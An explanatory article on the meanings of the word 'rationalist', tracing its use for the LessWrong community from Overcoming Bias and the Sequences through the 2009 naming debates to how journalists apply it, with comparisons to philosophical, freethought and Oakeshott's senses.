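# "Rationalist": how the LessWrong community got its name and what the word means

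## What does "rationalist" mean here, and what else can it mean?

"Rationalist" is the usual name for a member of the rationalist community, a social and intellectual movement that grew up around a handful of websites. The earliest was Overcoming Bias, a blog on errors of judgment that began in November 2006. Its main authors were the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's essays of 2006 to 2009 on how to reason, now called the Sequences, became the community's founding texts. In February 2009 he opened the forum LessWrong, which remains the community's main meeting place online. The psychiatrist who writes as Scott Alexander became known through his writing on LessWrong, then started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and its successor, Astral Codex Ten, in January 2021. Offline, the community is strongest in the San Francisco Bay Area. It shares many people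 with AI safety research and with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good.

Even inside this circle the word has two senses. It can mean anyone who works at reasoning well (the practitioner sense) or anyone who belongs to the social group (the member sense). A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Distancing EA from rationality is foolish*, marks the difference with a capital letter. "Capital R" Rationality is the actual community around Berkeley, with its jargon and customs, including polyamory; "small r" rationality is the general habit of using reason and evidence. Someone can easily be a rationalist in one sense and not the other. The blogger Aspden's joke, "Like most rationalists, I do not identify as a rationalist" (2021), depends on the word having both senses.

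### What the community means by rationality

Yudkowsky gave the standard two-part definition in *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* in March 2009. Epistemic rationality is "systematically improving the accuracy of your beliefs". Someone who believes there is a bookcase against a bare wall has an inaccurate mental map of the room, and will discover the error when they go to get a book. Instrumental rationality is "systematically achieving your values", which means choosing the actions that lead to the outcomes you rank highest. Yudkowsky sometimes calls this "winning", but adds that it need not disadvantage anyone else, since a person's values can include other people.

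The standards for both come from mathematics, with probability theory for beliefs and decision theory for actions. Yudkowsky's example is a well-known finding from experimental psychology. People who read a description of a man called Bill sometimes rate "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz" as more probable than "Bill plays jazz". This is wrong whatever Bill is like, because every accountant who plays jazz plays jazz, and the probability of A and B together can never be higher than the probability of A. Yudkowsky calls such a judgment "non-Bayesian". Strictly, "Bayesian" describes beliefs that fit a coherent probability distribution, and decisions that maximise expected value given those beliefs. People in the community usually use it more loosely, to mean holding beliefs by degrees and changing them by the right amount when evidence arrives.

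Bayes' theorem gives the right amount. Suppose that in some town it rains on 20 nights out of 100. After a rainy night the pavement is wet 95% of the time; after a dry night it is wet 10% of the time, because of the street cleaners. Someone who has just woken up should put the chance that it rained at 20%. Then they look out and see a wet pavement. Of 100 mornings, 19 have a wet pavement after rain and 8 have one after a dry night, so the chance of rain is now 19 in 27:

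P(rain | wet) = (0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80) ≈ 0.70

Next they notice that the roofs of the parked cars are dry. If roofs are dry on 10% of wet-pavement mornings when it has rained and 90% when it hasn't, the 19 cases with rain shrink to 1.9 and the 8 without rain shrink to 7.2. The chance of rain falls back to about 21%.

Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can do this calculation in full for most real questions. He therefore runs a whole site instead of posting a page of axioms, because people also have to learn their own flaws and stop deceiving themselves. He does not ask anyone to suppress feeling. He rejects Mr Spock of *Star Trek* as a model and says that hunches and emotions can also be more or less accurate. The stereotype of the unfeeling rationalist has survived anyway. In *Some Clarifications On Rationalist Blogging* (2019), Scott Alexander complained that whenever he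 wrote anything subtler than a "strawman of an evil robot who doesn't understand love", someone on social media announced that he had given up on rationality.

Yudkowsky was not very attached to the word. He advised readers to replace "rational" with "foozal" throughout the essay, and to strive for foozality if that changed the connotations. The community kept "rationalist", a name it shares with several older groups.

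### The philosophers' rationalist

In philosophy, rationalists hold that we gain some of our concepts and knowledge independently of the senses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rationalism vs. Empiricism* (2004). Empiricists trace all of it back to sense experience. Descartes, Spinoza and Leibniz are usually classed as rationalists, and Locke, Berkeley and Hume as empiricists. Rationalists are said to hold some mix of three theses: that we can grasp some truths by intellect alone and deduce others from them, that we are born with some knowledge, and that we are born with some concepts.

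The division between rationalists and empiricists is neater in textbooks than it was in practice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Continental Rationalism* notes that Descartes, Spinoza and Leibniz did not share a single set of doctrines, and that the label was largely applied to them later. Locke, the standard example of an empiricist, thought that reason could establish moral truths. Alberto Vanzo, a historian of philosophy, cites a colleague's finding that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* first recorded this meaning of "rationalism" only in the early twentieth century.

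This sense gets the LessWrong community's main idea backwards. The Sequences tell readers to let observation move their beliefs and to distrust the unaided mind because it is full of biases. A LessWrong post titled *Can we stop using the word "rationalism"?* says that the philosophers' rationalism "strongly contradicts the stuff we call rationalism". Aspden argued that people who attack the modern movement for trusting reason too much have a good argument against the old philosophy (which he dates, somewhat early, to the sixteenth century) but a weaker one against the new movement.

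Treating the theorems of probability theory as laws of thought does not make the community rationalist in Leibniz's sense, even if probability theory is a product of pure reason. According to the later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, scholars mostly agree that empiricists accept intuition and deduction too. And Yudkowsky defends Bayesian updating on the ground that he expects it to produce accurate beliefs. But Aspden's reply only covers doctrine. A person can sincerely believe in evidence and still, in practice, put too much weight on a long chain of argument. That criticism doesn't depend on whether the community is rationalist in Descartes's sense.

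### The freethinkers' rationalist

A better match is the freethinkers' sense of the word, in which a rationalist is someone who rejects religious authority as a ground for belief. British freethinkers founded the Rationalist Press Association in 1899 to publish cheap books in this spirit. Its best-known supporter was the philosopher Bertrand Russell. He was an Honorary Associate from 1928 until his death, according to the editors of his *My Religious Reminiscences* (1938), which he wrote for *The Rationalist Annual*. The Association shortened its name to the Rationalist Association in 2002.

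Russell's speech about the Association, *Why I Am A Rationalist*, has passages that would fit on LessWrong. He says that people are not completely rational and probably never will be, but that the nearest approach they can manage "is sure to be all to the good". He calls himself "an unrepentant Rationalist" in the speech, which the Rationalist Society of Australia still has on its website. In *Sceptical Essays* (1928) he proposed that one should not believe a proposition when there is no ground whatever for supposing it true, a doctrine he feared would seem wildly paradoxical. LessWrong readers would agree, and would also want to estimate how probable the proposition was.

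The two groups also have similar religious views. In the forum's 2023 survey of 558 users, 67% described themselves as atheists. But Russell's rationalists opposed churches and church-run schools, while the Sequences are mainly about errors in the reader's own thinking. Rationalists in 1930 also didn't need to think about probability.

Among freethinkers, "rationalist" had also become something like the name of a denomination before the internet existed. In *Am I An Atheist Or An Agnostic?*, Russell recalls that his father meant him to be "brought up as a Rationalist", but the Court of Chancery gave him a Christian education instead. The word as used there is closer to the name of a group that a child can be raised in than to a description of how someone thinks.

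This sense is still current in India, where newspapers use "rationalist" for campaigners against superstition and self-proclaimed holy men. One of the most prominent was Narendra Dabholkar, a doctor who founded an anti-superstition organisation in Maharashtra in 1989. Gunmen killed him in Pune in August 2013 and killed two other rationalists, Govind Pansare and M. M. Kalburgi, in 2015. These campaigners have no connection with LessWrong, but a news search for "rationalist" will turn up both groups.

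### Oakeshott's rationalist

The English political philosopher Michael Oakeshott used the word as a criticism. In "Rationalism in Politics", a 1947 essay that gave its name to a 1962 book, he distinguished technical knowledge, which people can write down as rules, from practical knowledge, which they can learn only by working alongside someone who already has it. A cookery book, for example, contains technical knowledge, but owning one isn't enough to make someone a cook. Oakeshott's Rationalist believes that all knowledge is technical, and so dismisses tradition and treats politics as a series of problems to solve with technique.

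Oakeshott was writing about planners and ideologues, sixty years before the Sequences, but his criticism partly applies to them. They try to teach good judgment through essays, which Oakeshott would presumably have said cannot be done. Yudkowsky partly concedes the point in the 2009 essay, where he says that the formal rules leave "a whole further art" to learn. He conceded more in the preface to the book edition of the Sequences, where he wrote that his largest mistake was failing to see that the hard part was working out how to practise this way of thinking, not knowing the theory.

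### Rationalists before the community

Eric Raymond, a programmer best known for *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, a work on open-source software, thinks there were people like the LessWrong rationalists decades before the community existed. In *Rationalism before the Sequences* (2021), he describes scattered bright, bookish people in the 1960s and 1970s who wanted to think better and had to assemble the method themselves. Their most useful source was General Semantics, a discipline that Alfred Korzybski founded in the 1930s. Its best-known maxim, "the map is not the territory", recurs throughout Yudkowsky's writing. They took the habit of treating philosophical puzzles as problems with language from analytic philosophy, and a rhetoric for loosening one's grip on beliefs from Zen Buddhism. Their ambition came from science fiction. In Robert Heinlein's story "Gulf" (1949), a spy falls in with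 a secret society of ordinary humans who have trained themselves to reason clearly under any stress, and the teenage Raymond wanted to be one of them.

The evidence is mostly memoir, but Raymond did some checking. He asked Yudkowsky about his reading and found that he had read 18 of the 26 sources on a list. The 18 include S. I. Hayakawa's popular treatment of Korzybski's ideas, but not Korzybski's own *Science and Sanity*. Raymond also showed a draft to Nancy Lebovitz, a former LessWrong moderator he had known since the 1970s, who told him it was full of things she already knew. These checks make the idea of a common stock of books fairly convincing, but Raymond's estimate that dozens, possibly hundreds, of people drew on it is a guess.

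Eric Raymond uses "rationalist" in retrospect. He says he avoided the word at the time because he knew what philosophers meant by it, and he writes that the correct term for Yudkowsky's followers is "skeptical empiricists". The forerunners he describes are rationalists only in the practitioner sense, not as members of a group, because, as he says, "we didn't have a community". In a comment that appears in *All of Eric Raymond's Comments + Replies*, he calls one of his own essays "rationalist" in the strictest Yudkowskian sense, though he wrote it seven years before Yudkowsky's movement began.

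Yudkowsky replied under the 2021 essay that he endorsed the history, though "not every single line of it". Raymond had described truth as predictive power over future observations, and Yudkowsky objected that a statement's meaning does not lie in its predictions. He argued that galaxies still exist after the expansion of the universe has carried them out of sight, and that this claim means something even though nobody can ever test it. Raymond answered that the claim still comes down to what one would see if one could look. "Skeptical empiricist" therefore fits Yudkowsky only loosely, because he wants evidence to govern what people believe but does not think it determines what a belief means.

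### Telling the senses apart

Journalists often extend the word to a wider Bay Area scene. The critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres include rationalism as the R in TESCREAL, their acronym for seven movements they treat as one bundle.

| Sense | People it covers | Who uses it | Clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical | Descartes, Spinoza, Leibniz and their allies | Philosophers, historians | "Empiricist" is somewhere nearby |
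| Freethought | Opponents of religious authority and superstition | Secularist societies, Indian newspapers | Churches, miracles, holy men |
| Oakeshott's | Planners who trust rules over experience | Political theorists, often conservative | A reproach, with talk of tradition |
| Practitioner | Anyone who works at reasoning well | LessWrong writers, Raymond | One can be better or worse at it |
| Member | The social group around LessWrong | Members and their neighbours | "The rationalists", meetups, Berkeley |
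| Press | Members, and often people near them | Journalists | Silicon Valley, AI, money |
| Critics' | Members, as part of a larger ideology | Gebru, Torres and others | A list of other -isms |

In "Rationalists in Kerala have challenged the healer to a public test", the word has the freethought sense, which is clear from the challenge to a healer even without the location. "She is a better rationalist than anyone at the meetup" uses the practitioner sense because it is about skill, although the people at the meetup are probably also rationalists in the member sense. "The lab's safety team is full of rationalists" is ambiguous. In a newspaper, it could mean people who post on LessWrong, effective altruists who have never opened the Sequences, or just engineers who worry about AI. The reader can't tell which unless the reporter mentions a forum, an organisation or what the engineers call themselves.

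## How did the word become the community's name, and why did no other name replace it?

The practitioner sense came first. On 22 November 2006, in the first month of Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky compared rationality to a martial art. He argued that anyone with a normal brain can learn to use it better, just as anyone with a normal hand can learn to make a fist, and he asked why nobody had opened dojos for rationality. One reader, whose PhD adviser had taught them to catch their own mistakes, replied that universities were those dojos. Yudkowsky answered that studying physics to become more rational is like playing tennis to build muscle. Studying physics helps somewhat, he said, but it isn't systematic, and it ignores what psychologists had recently learned about bias.

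On this view, "rationalist" is a word like "boxer", which describes anyone who practices the skill, wherever they train. Yudkowsky also wrote that the main obstacle to rationality dojos was that nobody knew how to teach the skills or measure them. This probably helped the word come to mean a member of the community. Two boxers can quickly find out which of them is better by fighting, but reasoning has no such test, and it is much easier to see who reads the blog and comes to the meetups than who thinks well.

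By February 2009 the use of the word had begun to shift. At an Overcoming Bias meetup, Yudkowsky broke an awkward silence by asking everyone how they had started out as rationalists. He then put the same question to readers of the new forum in a post titled *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story*, which implies that they have one. In the LessWrong post he asks what event led to people's "first beginning to aspire to rationality", while in the announcement on Overcoming Bias he asks what led to "their becoming rationalists". The LessWrong version includes a passage marked as a later addition, so he may have softened the phrase afterwards.

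Some of the answers are purely about thinking. One commenter had given up eggs as a child because potential chickens deserved respect, then noticed at about eleven that they also supported abortion because potential humans didn't. They concluded that their brain was telling them what they wanted to hear. But so many people named discovering Overcoming Bias as their turning point that Yudkowsky added a request to say which insight had done it, and in which post if possible. For these readers, becoming a rationalist and finding the blog were already hard to separate. An Iraq war veteran who was new to the forum treated the word as local vocabulary, writing that they had changed from a "believer" into "what people at this site appear to call a 'rationalist'".

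### The naming thread of April 2009

Two months after the forum opened, a member called badger asked in *What's in a name?* what members should call themselves. "Rationalist" was already the usual word, badger wrote, but it might presume too much. "Aspiring rationalist" avoided that problem but was awkward in conversation. A word unique to the site might cut members off from everyone else. badger asked for one suggestion per comment so that people could vote.

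The safest candidate was "Less Wrong reader". Its main defender thought that any convenient name would bring out tribal instincts the group was better off without. It was also more helpful than "rationalist" to people who had never heard of the group, because they could look up the site. Another member hoped it would one day sound like "Fellow of the Royal Society". But badger wanted a word for what people in the group were trying to be, not what they read.

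The proposed name "Cartographer" came from the community's favourite maxim about maps and territories. Its supporters pointed out that Freemasons don't cut stone and have kept their name for centuries. The word had no existing meaning in the theory of knowledge, and the group could confer it on outsiders who did good work, much as the economist Greg Mankiw had enrolled people who shared his views on taxes in a "Pigou Club". But members might not want to tell a sceptical relative that they had joined the College of Cartographers and that it had nothing to do with maps. Several people liked the name because it sounded like a secret society, while others thought this would put off school boards and heads of university departments.

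"Evidentialist" seemed more polite than "rationalist" because it implies only that the other person has overlooked some evidence, not that they are irrational. But philosophers already used the word for a theory of justification, and the forum was less concerned with evidence than with what people do with it. "Optimizer" was ambiguous in the same way as "rationalist", since it could describe someone who makes optimal decisions or someone who only tries to.

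"Bayesian" would have been the most exact name, and members rejected it partly for that reason. One of them wrote that "nothing made of quarks can be Bayesian". A computer could update every hypothesis about a tiny universe with known physics, but the number of hypotheses about the real world grows at least exponentially, and no physical brain or machine could go through them all. Another worry was that the movement would spoil a good technical term if it went wrong. Someone also observed that most posts on LessWrong would work just as well if their authors were frequentists, who interpret probability as long-run frequency, or couldn't do the mathematics at all.

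The thread also discussed "x-rationalist", where the x stood for "extreme", until someone said it aloud and noticed that it sounded like "ex-rationalist". Commenters had a long exchange about *beisutsukai*, Yudkowsky's pseudo-Japanese coinage for a user of Bayes, and whether its first s should be a z, but the thread ended without agreement on a name.

One member had argued that a community can't choose its name by vote, any more than the French can vote English words out of their language. If people used "rationalist" a lot, the member said, that might be the name, and this is roughly what happened. The same member predicted that if the site ever began campaigning in the wider world, its opponents were as likely as not to choose the name. That was at best half right, since critics picked up a word that members were already using. Another participant predicted that a major news outlet would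 one day write about the two sites and repeat whatever they called themselves. This participant therefore thought the question was worth a couple of weeks' work, but members didn't do that work.

### The objections, and the replies to them

In June 2009 a search of LessWrong for "rationalist" returned exactly 1,000 hits, a number so round that it may have been the search engine's limit. The post *My concerns about the term ‘rationalist’* reported the figure and argued that the label was bad for the people who used it and bad publicity.

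The word's associations made it bad publicity. One regular visitor said they became suspicious whenever it appeared because it reminded them of Ayn Rand, the novelist whose followers also claim reason as their guide. A post called "Mate selection for the male rationalist" had already been retitled "Mate selection for the men here". In a separate discussion, a critic blamed the word's reputation on twentieth-century experts who had defended lobotomies and motorways through city centres as rational.

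The usual reply was that people need a short word for something they mention all the time. A defender of the original title wrote out a version without "rationalist", which began with "the male who values the use of a properly weighted Bayesian model" and would have been too long to attract many readers. This defender also noted that Republicans and Democrats manage well with names that don't describe them. Others proposed saying "rationalist" on the forum and something else outside it. But LessWrong was a public website that people linked to whenever they wanted to explain some error of reasoning, so outsiders would see the word anyway.

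"Keep Your Identity Small", an essay by the programmer and investor Paul Graham, raised a deeper worry. Graham argued that someone who identifies as an X has trouble thinking clearly about anything connected with being an X. On LessWrong, the danger is that people judge an idea by whether it resembles what a rationalist would think, because this is quicker than judging whether it is true. One commenter pointed to a footnote in which Graham allows that being a scientist might be an identity worth keeping, and said the same should hold for an aspiring rationalist. The poster replied that just wanting to follow the evidence would be safer.

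Another commenter borrowed a distinction from law, arguing that unlike a Christian or a communist, who is committed to conclusions, a rationalist is committed only to a procedure for reaching them and could in principle reach any conclusion. A member called Jack objected that beliefs about the right procedure are also beliefs about the world, including how human brains work, and that people can be just as stubborn about them. He added that taking the truth from the Bible is a procedure too, and that the forum plainly had shared conclusions, since it had very few outspoken evangelicals. The commenter who had made the distinction conceded that the label could easily come to mean "atheist male computer programmer using bayesian rules".

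Jack had the stronger argument. In the forum's 2023 survey, 89% of those who answered gave their sex at birth as male, and more than half worked or studied in computing. The survey reaches only people who choose to fill it in, but its results fit the stereotype of 2009 well. When members share a conclusion, it is also hard to tell whether it came from their method or from the company they keep. One long-time lurker complained in the same thread that members hardly ever considered violence as a strategy and voted down comments that did. Another member replied that non-violence might simply work better, which could also be true.

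In January 2011 a LessWrong post asked people to say "rationality" instead of "rationalism", because the suffix "-ism" makes a subject of study sound like a creed. The post gave search counts for the site: 3,720 for "rationality", 1,210 for "rationalist" and 251 for "rationalism". These counts are very rough, since a commenter got about four thousand for the plural "rationalists" alone, but they support the reply that hardly anyone on LessWrong talked about "rationalism" anyway. The objection also applies to "rationalist", which was common by any count and sounds just as much like the name of a believer. One commenter thought the terminology was too deeply embedded to abandon, but advised against using it with outsiders, who would think less of anyone who described themselves that way.

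Philosophers use "rationalist" for the opponents of empiricism, but this bothered members less than one might expect. In the naming thread, the main champion of "aspiring rationalist" was content to let anyone "hellbent on confusing us with Spinoza" stay confused. In *Why I Am Not Rene Descartes* (2014), Scott Alexander replied to a blogger who had rejected the movement for being against empiricism. He compared this to opposing the libertarian politician Ron Paul because philosophers use "libertarian" for believers in free will.

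The longest-lasting objection is that the word doesn't distinguish people who practise a method from members of a group. In a 2020 discussion on LessWrong, one member said that Yudkowsky had originally used "rationalist" for people who practise truth-seeking, and that it had gradually come to mean the people who gathered around his essays. The member said outsiders had sped up this change, because someone's parents or a programmer in San Francisco might know only that certain acquaintances are "into that". For a year, this member had used "rationalist" only for people who had made a serious study of truth-seeking, and had called the group "LessWrong folk" or "Berkeley Rationality Community". Someone replied that most outsiders would still say "the rationalists".

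Members also treated time in the community as training in rationality. In an analysis of one of the forum's surveys, Scott Alexander (who then wrote as Yvain) looked at whether people with more rationalist "training" gave different answers. A commenter pointed out that Alexander had measured time and standing in the community, not any particular training. The shortcut is understandable because time in a community is easy to ask about, but it assumes that belonging makes people better at reasoning, which a sceptic would want to test. Defining rationalists by membership also leaves out people who reason well but don't belong. Another critic compared it to defining a philosopher as someone with a job in a philosophy department, which would exclude Socrates.

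### Why "aspiring rationalist" did not last

"Aspiring rationalist" seemed to answer several of these objections, because it made no boast and reminded people that they were supposed to be improving. But as early as April 2009, some members thought the modesty was misplaced. Aspiring to something suggests that you might one day achieve it and could then presumably drop the adjective, but nobody expected to finish becoming rational. Someone else suggested that "rationalist" might already mean a person who practices a skill, as "pianist" means someone who plays the piano rather than someone who just likes it.

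Years later, *“Aspiring Rationalist” Considered Harmful* made the same comparison with a different instrument, arguing that calling yourself a guitarist doesn't mean you think you are Jimi Hendrix. "Rational" may describe a perfect standard, but so does "perfect", and people call each other perfectionists without implying that anyone is perfect. The ending "-ist" already means that a person is trying. "Aspiring" can even do harm, because an aspiring guitarist may only daydream about large audiences and never practise, while a guitarist has to play once in a while.

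One reply pointed out that not everyone wants to be a guitarist, but almost everyone wants to be rational and tries to think rationally from time to time, so it was unclear what a person would have to do to *not* be a rationalist. The respondent suggested "epistemologist", which is one syllable shorter than "aspiring rationalist".

A longtime member made the guitar comparison independently, after dutifully saying "aspiring rationalist" for a while and tiring of it. This member wrote that people who deliberately redirect their own thinking to reach truer beliefs, and have solved hard problems by doing so, are simply rationalists, and named a few, all from the community. Someone who had worked at the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that runs workshops on these skills, replied that they fitted the description exactly. Yet people had told them to their face that they were not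 a rationalist, because they pursued the same aims in a style the community found nutty. They also brought up Elon Musk, who seems to care about what is true and has certainly solved some problems. If he doesn't count, they argued, then people are going by a feeling about who belongs.

The best explanation of why changing the word never fixed the problem is that skill in reasoning is hard to observe. Anyone can hear whether a guitarist plays, but until there is a comparable check for reasoning, people will judge skill partly by membership. "Aspiring rationalist" would have become a longer name for the same group, with the same ambiguity.

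The name was also hard to change in practice. Another prominent member, who had avoided the label for most of their life, recently explained why they now accept it. They wrote that nobody had chosen the name and that it had spread largely because other people wanted something to call the group, as had happened with neoliberalism and New Atheism. A company could rename itself, but to get strangers on social media to say "aspiring rationalist", members would have had to correct them every time, and few were willing to annoy people that much.

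### Adjacent, post- and capital R

People who disliked the name mostly added a qualifier to it. "Rationalist-adjacent" describes people who have friends in the community, read its blogs or go to its parties, but don't claim membership. The term is common enough that the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) specifically asks readers who think they are "more just rationalist adjacent" to take part. The organiser wants their answers partly because they make a good control group.

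"Post-rationalist" implies that a person came through the community and moved away from its outlook, or wants to signal some distance from its orthodoxy. Many post-rationalists gathered on a part of Twitter known as TPOT, for "this part of Twitter". They are a small minority on LessWrong itself. In the 2023 survey, 4% of respondents said they considered themselves members of the post-rationality community, and 12% said "sorta". Post-rationalists have by definition moved on from the site, so the figure there is likely to be low and doesn't show how many there are overall.

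It is hard to find out how many people accept the plain label "rationalist". The best figure is for a neighbouring audience. In *Some Clarifications On Rationalist Blogging*, Scott Alexander reported that only 13% of Slate Star Codex commenters identified as rationalists, and that almost none of the rationalists he knew in person commented there. He asked people to stop calling his comment section the "rationalist community". For LessWrong itself, one member guessed that under half of contributors would call themselves rationalists in the sense of belonging to a movement, but admitted that the survey under discussion couldn't settle it.

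Answers to other questions suggest how loose the membership is. In 2023, 60% of respondents had never been to a LessWrong meetup, and 38% had read all or nearly all of the Sequences. Sixteen people first learned that the Sequences existed from the survey question. A journalist would call most of these respondents rationalists, but a regular at the Berkeley parties would exclude some of them.

In *Guess I’m A Rationalist Now* (2025), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes adopting the name after many years of being, in effect, adjacent to the community. He had just attended LessOnline, a conference for rationalist bloggers in Berkeley. He told Scott Alexander that he was finally ready to become a Rationalist and asked whether there was an initiation ritual. Alexander replied that Aaronson had been initiated a decade ago without realising it, then corrected this to two decades.

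Aaronson gives four reasons he held out. He had found the community's preoccupation with superhuman AI inexplicable, until events changed his mind. He was a married professor with two children, while most members were in their twenties and lived in group houses, though by 2025 many had children too. The reverence for Yudkowsky had looked a little like a cult, but at the conference people argued with him as they would with anyone else. Aaronson's deepest reason was that he feared colleagues and strangers online would sneer at him, but he had stopped caring about that.

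None of the four has much to do with whether he reasons well. Aaronson says that all his beliefs are the same as before, and that his first act as a Rationalist was to argue with the others about free will and consciousness. He writes the word with a small r in his opening sentence but usually capitalizes it after that, as one would capitalize Methodist. He is using the word almost purely in the member sense, to say that he has joined a group without changing how he thinks.

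One of Aaronson's readers, who enjoys Scott Alexander's writing and would happily go to such a conference, still disliked the name. The reader thought it silly for a small movement to claim a description that hundreds of millions of other people could claim as fairly, and asked why it didn't call itself "The Good People". When a friend once called this reader "Rationalism-adjacent", the reader's reaction was "who, me?" Aaronson didn't defend the word, but told another commenter that he hadn't invented these names and gets annoyed when people try to score ideological points by refusing to use the accepted ones.

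## Whom do journalists mean by "rationalists"?

Journalists mostly adopted the name members already used, as one participant in the 2009 naming thread had predicted. They nearly always mean the community around LessWrong, but they differ on whom they include in it. Some articles conflate the community with the readers of one blog, and others include any technology executive who has picked up a few of its ideas.

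### From Harper's to Businessweek

Sam Frank's *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (Harper's, 2015) was one of the early magazine portraits of the community. The word first appears there in a quotation from the Tumblr page of Blake Masters, then a law student at Stanford, who had listed "Aspiring rationalist/Bayesian" among his beliefs. Frank himself uses the word in lower case and doesn't define it, as when he mentions "young rationalists who had cut their teeth arguing on Yudkowsky's website."

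Frank writes about more than the community, though. His subtitle calls all his subjects "the apocalyptic libertarians of Silicon Valley", including the investor Peter Thiel and Vitalik Buterin, who invented the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The Substack writer befriendjamin later argued in *Call Them Rationalists* that "the Rationalist community" would have been a better term for many of these people. That term fits the people Frank met at Yudkowsky's AI institute in Berkeley, though it is less apt for Buterin, who had read the Sequences but told Frank he was a libertarian.

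The British journalist Tom Chivers published *The AI Does Not Hate You* in 2019, and Aaronson, in a review, called it the first book-length examination of "the modern rationalist community". The 2021 edition has a new title that includes the word "rationalist", *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*. Perhaps the publisher thought that buyers would now recognise the word, or perhaps it just liked the echo of Douglas Adams. The publisher's description still refers only to "a community of people who are trying to think rationally", while the reviewers it quotes write "the Rationalists".

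In June 2020 Scott Alexander took Slate Star Codex offline because a *New York Times* reporter, Cade Metz, was going to reveal his real name. The quarrel brought the community to the attention of people who had never read its blogs. Gideon Lewis-Kraus covered it in *The New Yorker*, and *The Framers and the Framed*, from The Scholar's Stage, calls his essay probably the best "neutral" piece on the subject. Lewis-Kraus wrote "rationalists" in lower case and described a subculture that takes pride in discussing objectionable ideas in an orderly way, which would make a style of argument their distinguishing trait.

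Metz's article appeared in February 2021. In its opening, which Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* reprints, Metz calls the blog "the epicenter of a community called the Rationalists" and says that they "aimed to re-examine the world through cold and careful thought". He then turns to the blog's commenters. One of them told him that they ranged from communists to anarcho-capitalists, and from a rocket scientist to a plumber. A reader could easily suppose that all the commenters were Rationalists, but Alexander had already pointed out that few of his commenters accepted the name.

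Later in the article Metz calls the blog "a window into the Silicon Valley psyche". Reason objected that it was very odd to treat a psychiatrist's blog as the embodiment of how an industry thinks. In at least one passage, quoted by Boing Boing (2021), Metz treats the groups as separate, describing an older article about the links between "the neoreactionaries, the Rationalists and Silicon Valley". (Neoreactionaries are a far-right movement that rejects democracy.) But the headline, which many more people read than a passage halfway down, was "Silicon Valley's Safe Space".

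Ellen Huet distinguished rationalists from effective altruists more carefully in Bloomberg Businessweek's *Silicon Valley's Obsession with the AI Apocalypse* (2023). She wrote after the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, when effective altruism, which he had funded, was better known than rationalism. Huet begins with Sonia Joseph, who at 14 read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long fan fiction that has brought many people to LessWrong, and became interested in rationalism and, through it, effective altruism. Huet calls the two "distinct but overlapping groups" and notes that some rationalists don't consider themselves effective altruists, and vice versa.

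### The Zizians and crime news

On 20 January 2025 a US Border Patrol agent died in a gunfight with two people during a traffic stop in Vermont. *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults* (Read, 2025) recounts that the *New York Post* first reported a "migrant suspect". But one of the two was an American student, and the other, who also died, was a German with a valid visa who had worked in finance. A blogger, Jessica Taylor, then recognised the dead suspect's name and wrote that this person "was involved with rationalist discourse" and had been "somewhat of a Ziz fan".

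Ziz is the blogger Ziz LaSota, whose followers the press calls Zizians. They came together around the Bay Area community and then turned against its organisations and leaders. Read nevertheless introduces the two people in the car as "Rationalists", which is a stronger claim than Taylor's. Read says he is using the word as an umbrella term for many people and groups with overlapping jobs, hobbies and institutions. The Zizians do count as Rationalists in that broad sense, but readers of the phrase "Rationalist cult" will probably imagine a branch of the community rather than a group that had fallen out with it. Similarly, outsiders call members of a breakaway Mormon sect Mormons, although the church in Salt Lake City does not.

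According to *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley* (Leslie, 2025), the Zizians despised mainstream rationalists and disrupted their events, once so aggressively that someone called the police, and most rationalists are appalled by them. The phrase leaves this out. Read writes of "at least six murders", but the six deaths Leslie describes include two Zizians, so the group may have killed closer to four people. One of the two died when their landlord fired back after a stabbing, and the other died in Vermont.

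Leslie is looser about who else counts as a rationalist. He writes that "the tech companies are full of rationalists", and in the next sentence names Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as people who have been influenced by rationalism or effective altruism, or have adopted ideas from them. He doesn't quite call them rationalists, but a hurried reader will think he did. Influence is a very low bar, because people can take ideas from a movement without belonging to it.

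Ozy Brennan, a member of the community, interviewed ten people connected with the Zizians and similar groups for the Asterisk article *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*. Brennan calls the community as a whole "remarkably functional". The article's title calls the groups rationalist cults, but its text describes them as "rationalist-adjacent", which is more exact. The qualifier would make the title longer and duller, which is probably why many such qualifiers get dropped.

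By August 2025, at least one local outlet expected any account of rationalists to mention the killings. That month Metz published a second long article on the community, about its meeting place in Berkeley and its winter solstice ceremony, and SFist (2025) complained that he never mentioned the Zizians. The *Times* had run a separate article about them on 6 July. Keeping the two stories apart was defensible, since the Zizians had rejected most of the people at the ceremony.

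### Jacob Coxon and political news

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and posted a warning that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune (2026), which called him an "AI insider". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) labelled him by his opinions. Neither description refers to where Coxon came from or whom he knew.

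The following week, *The Wall Street Journal* published a profile of Coxon. According to Josh Marshall's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), the profile placed Coxon's formative years in parts of the "rationalist" subculture in London, before he moved to the United States. The quotation marks are Marshall's and may not be the *Journal*'s. Marshall usually covers American politics, and he wrote that until then he had felt little need to learn about such groups. His column therefore shows the word reaching a new kind of reader.

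A day later, Huxiu's *性、AI与末日浩劫* (2026), a Chinese version of an English essay by Ian Duncan, traced Coxon's warning to the same subculture. It also reported that more than twenty members of Congress called for action after Coxon resigned.

The usual press definitions place rationalists in the San Francisco Bay Area. SFist calls the movement "Berkeley-based", and Leslie introduces it as one of San Francisco's tech subcultures. These descriptions leave out rationalists in London, even though LessWrong has always been a website that people can read anywhere.

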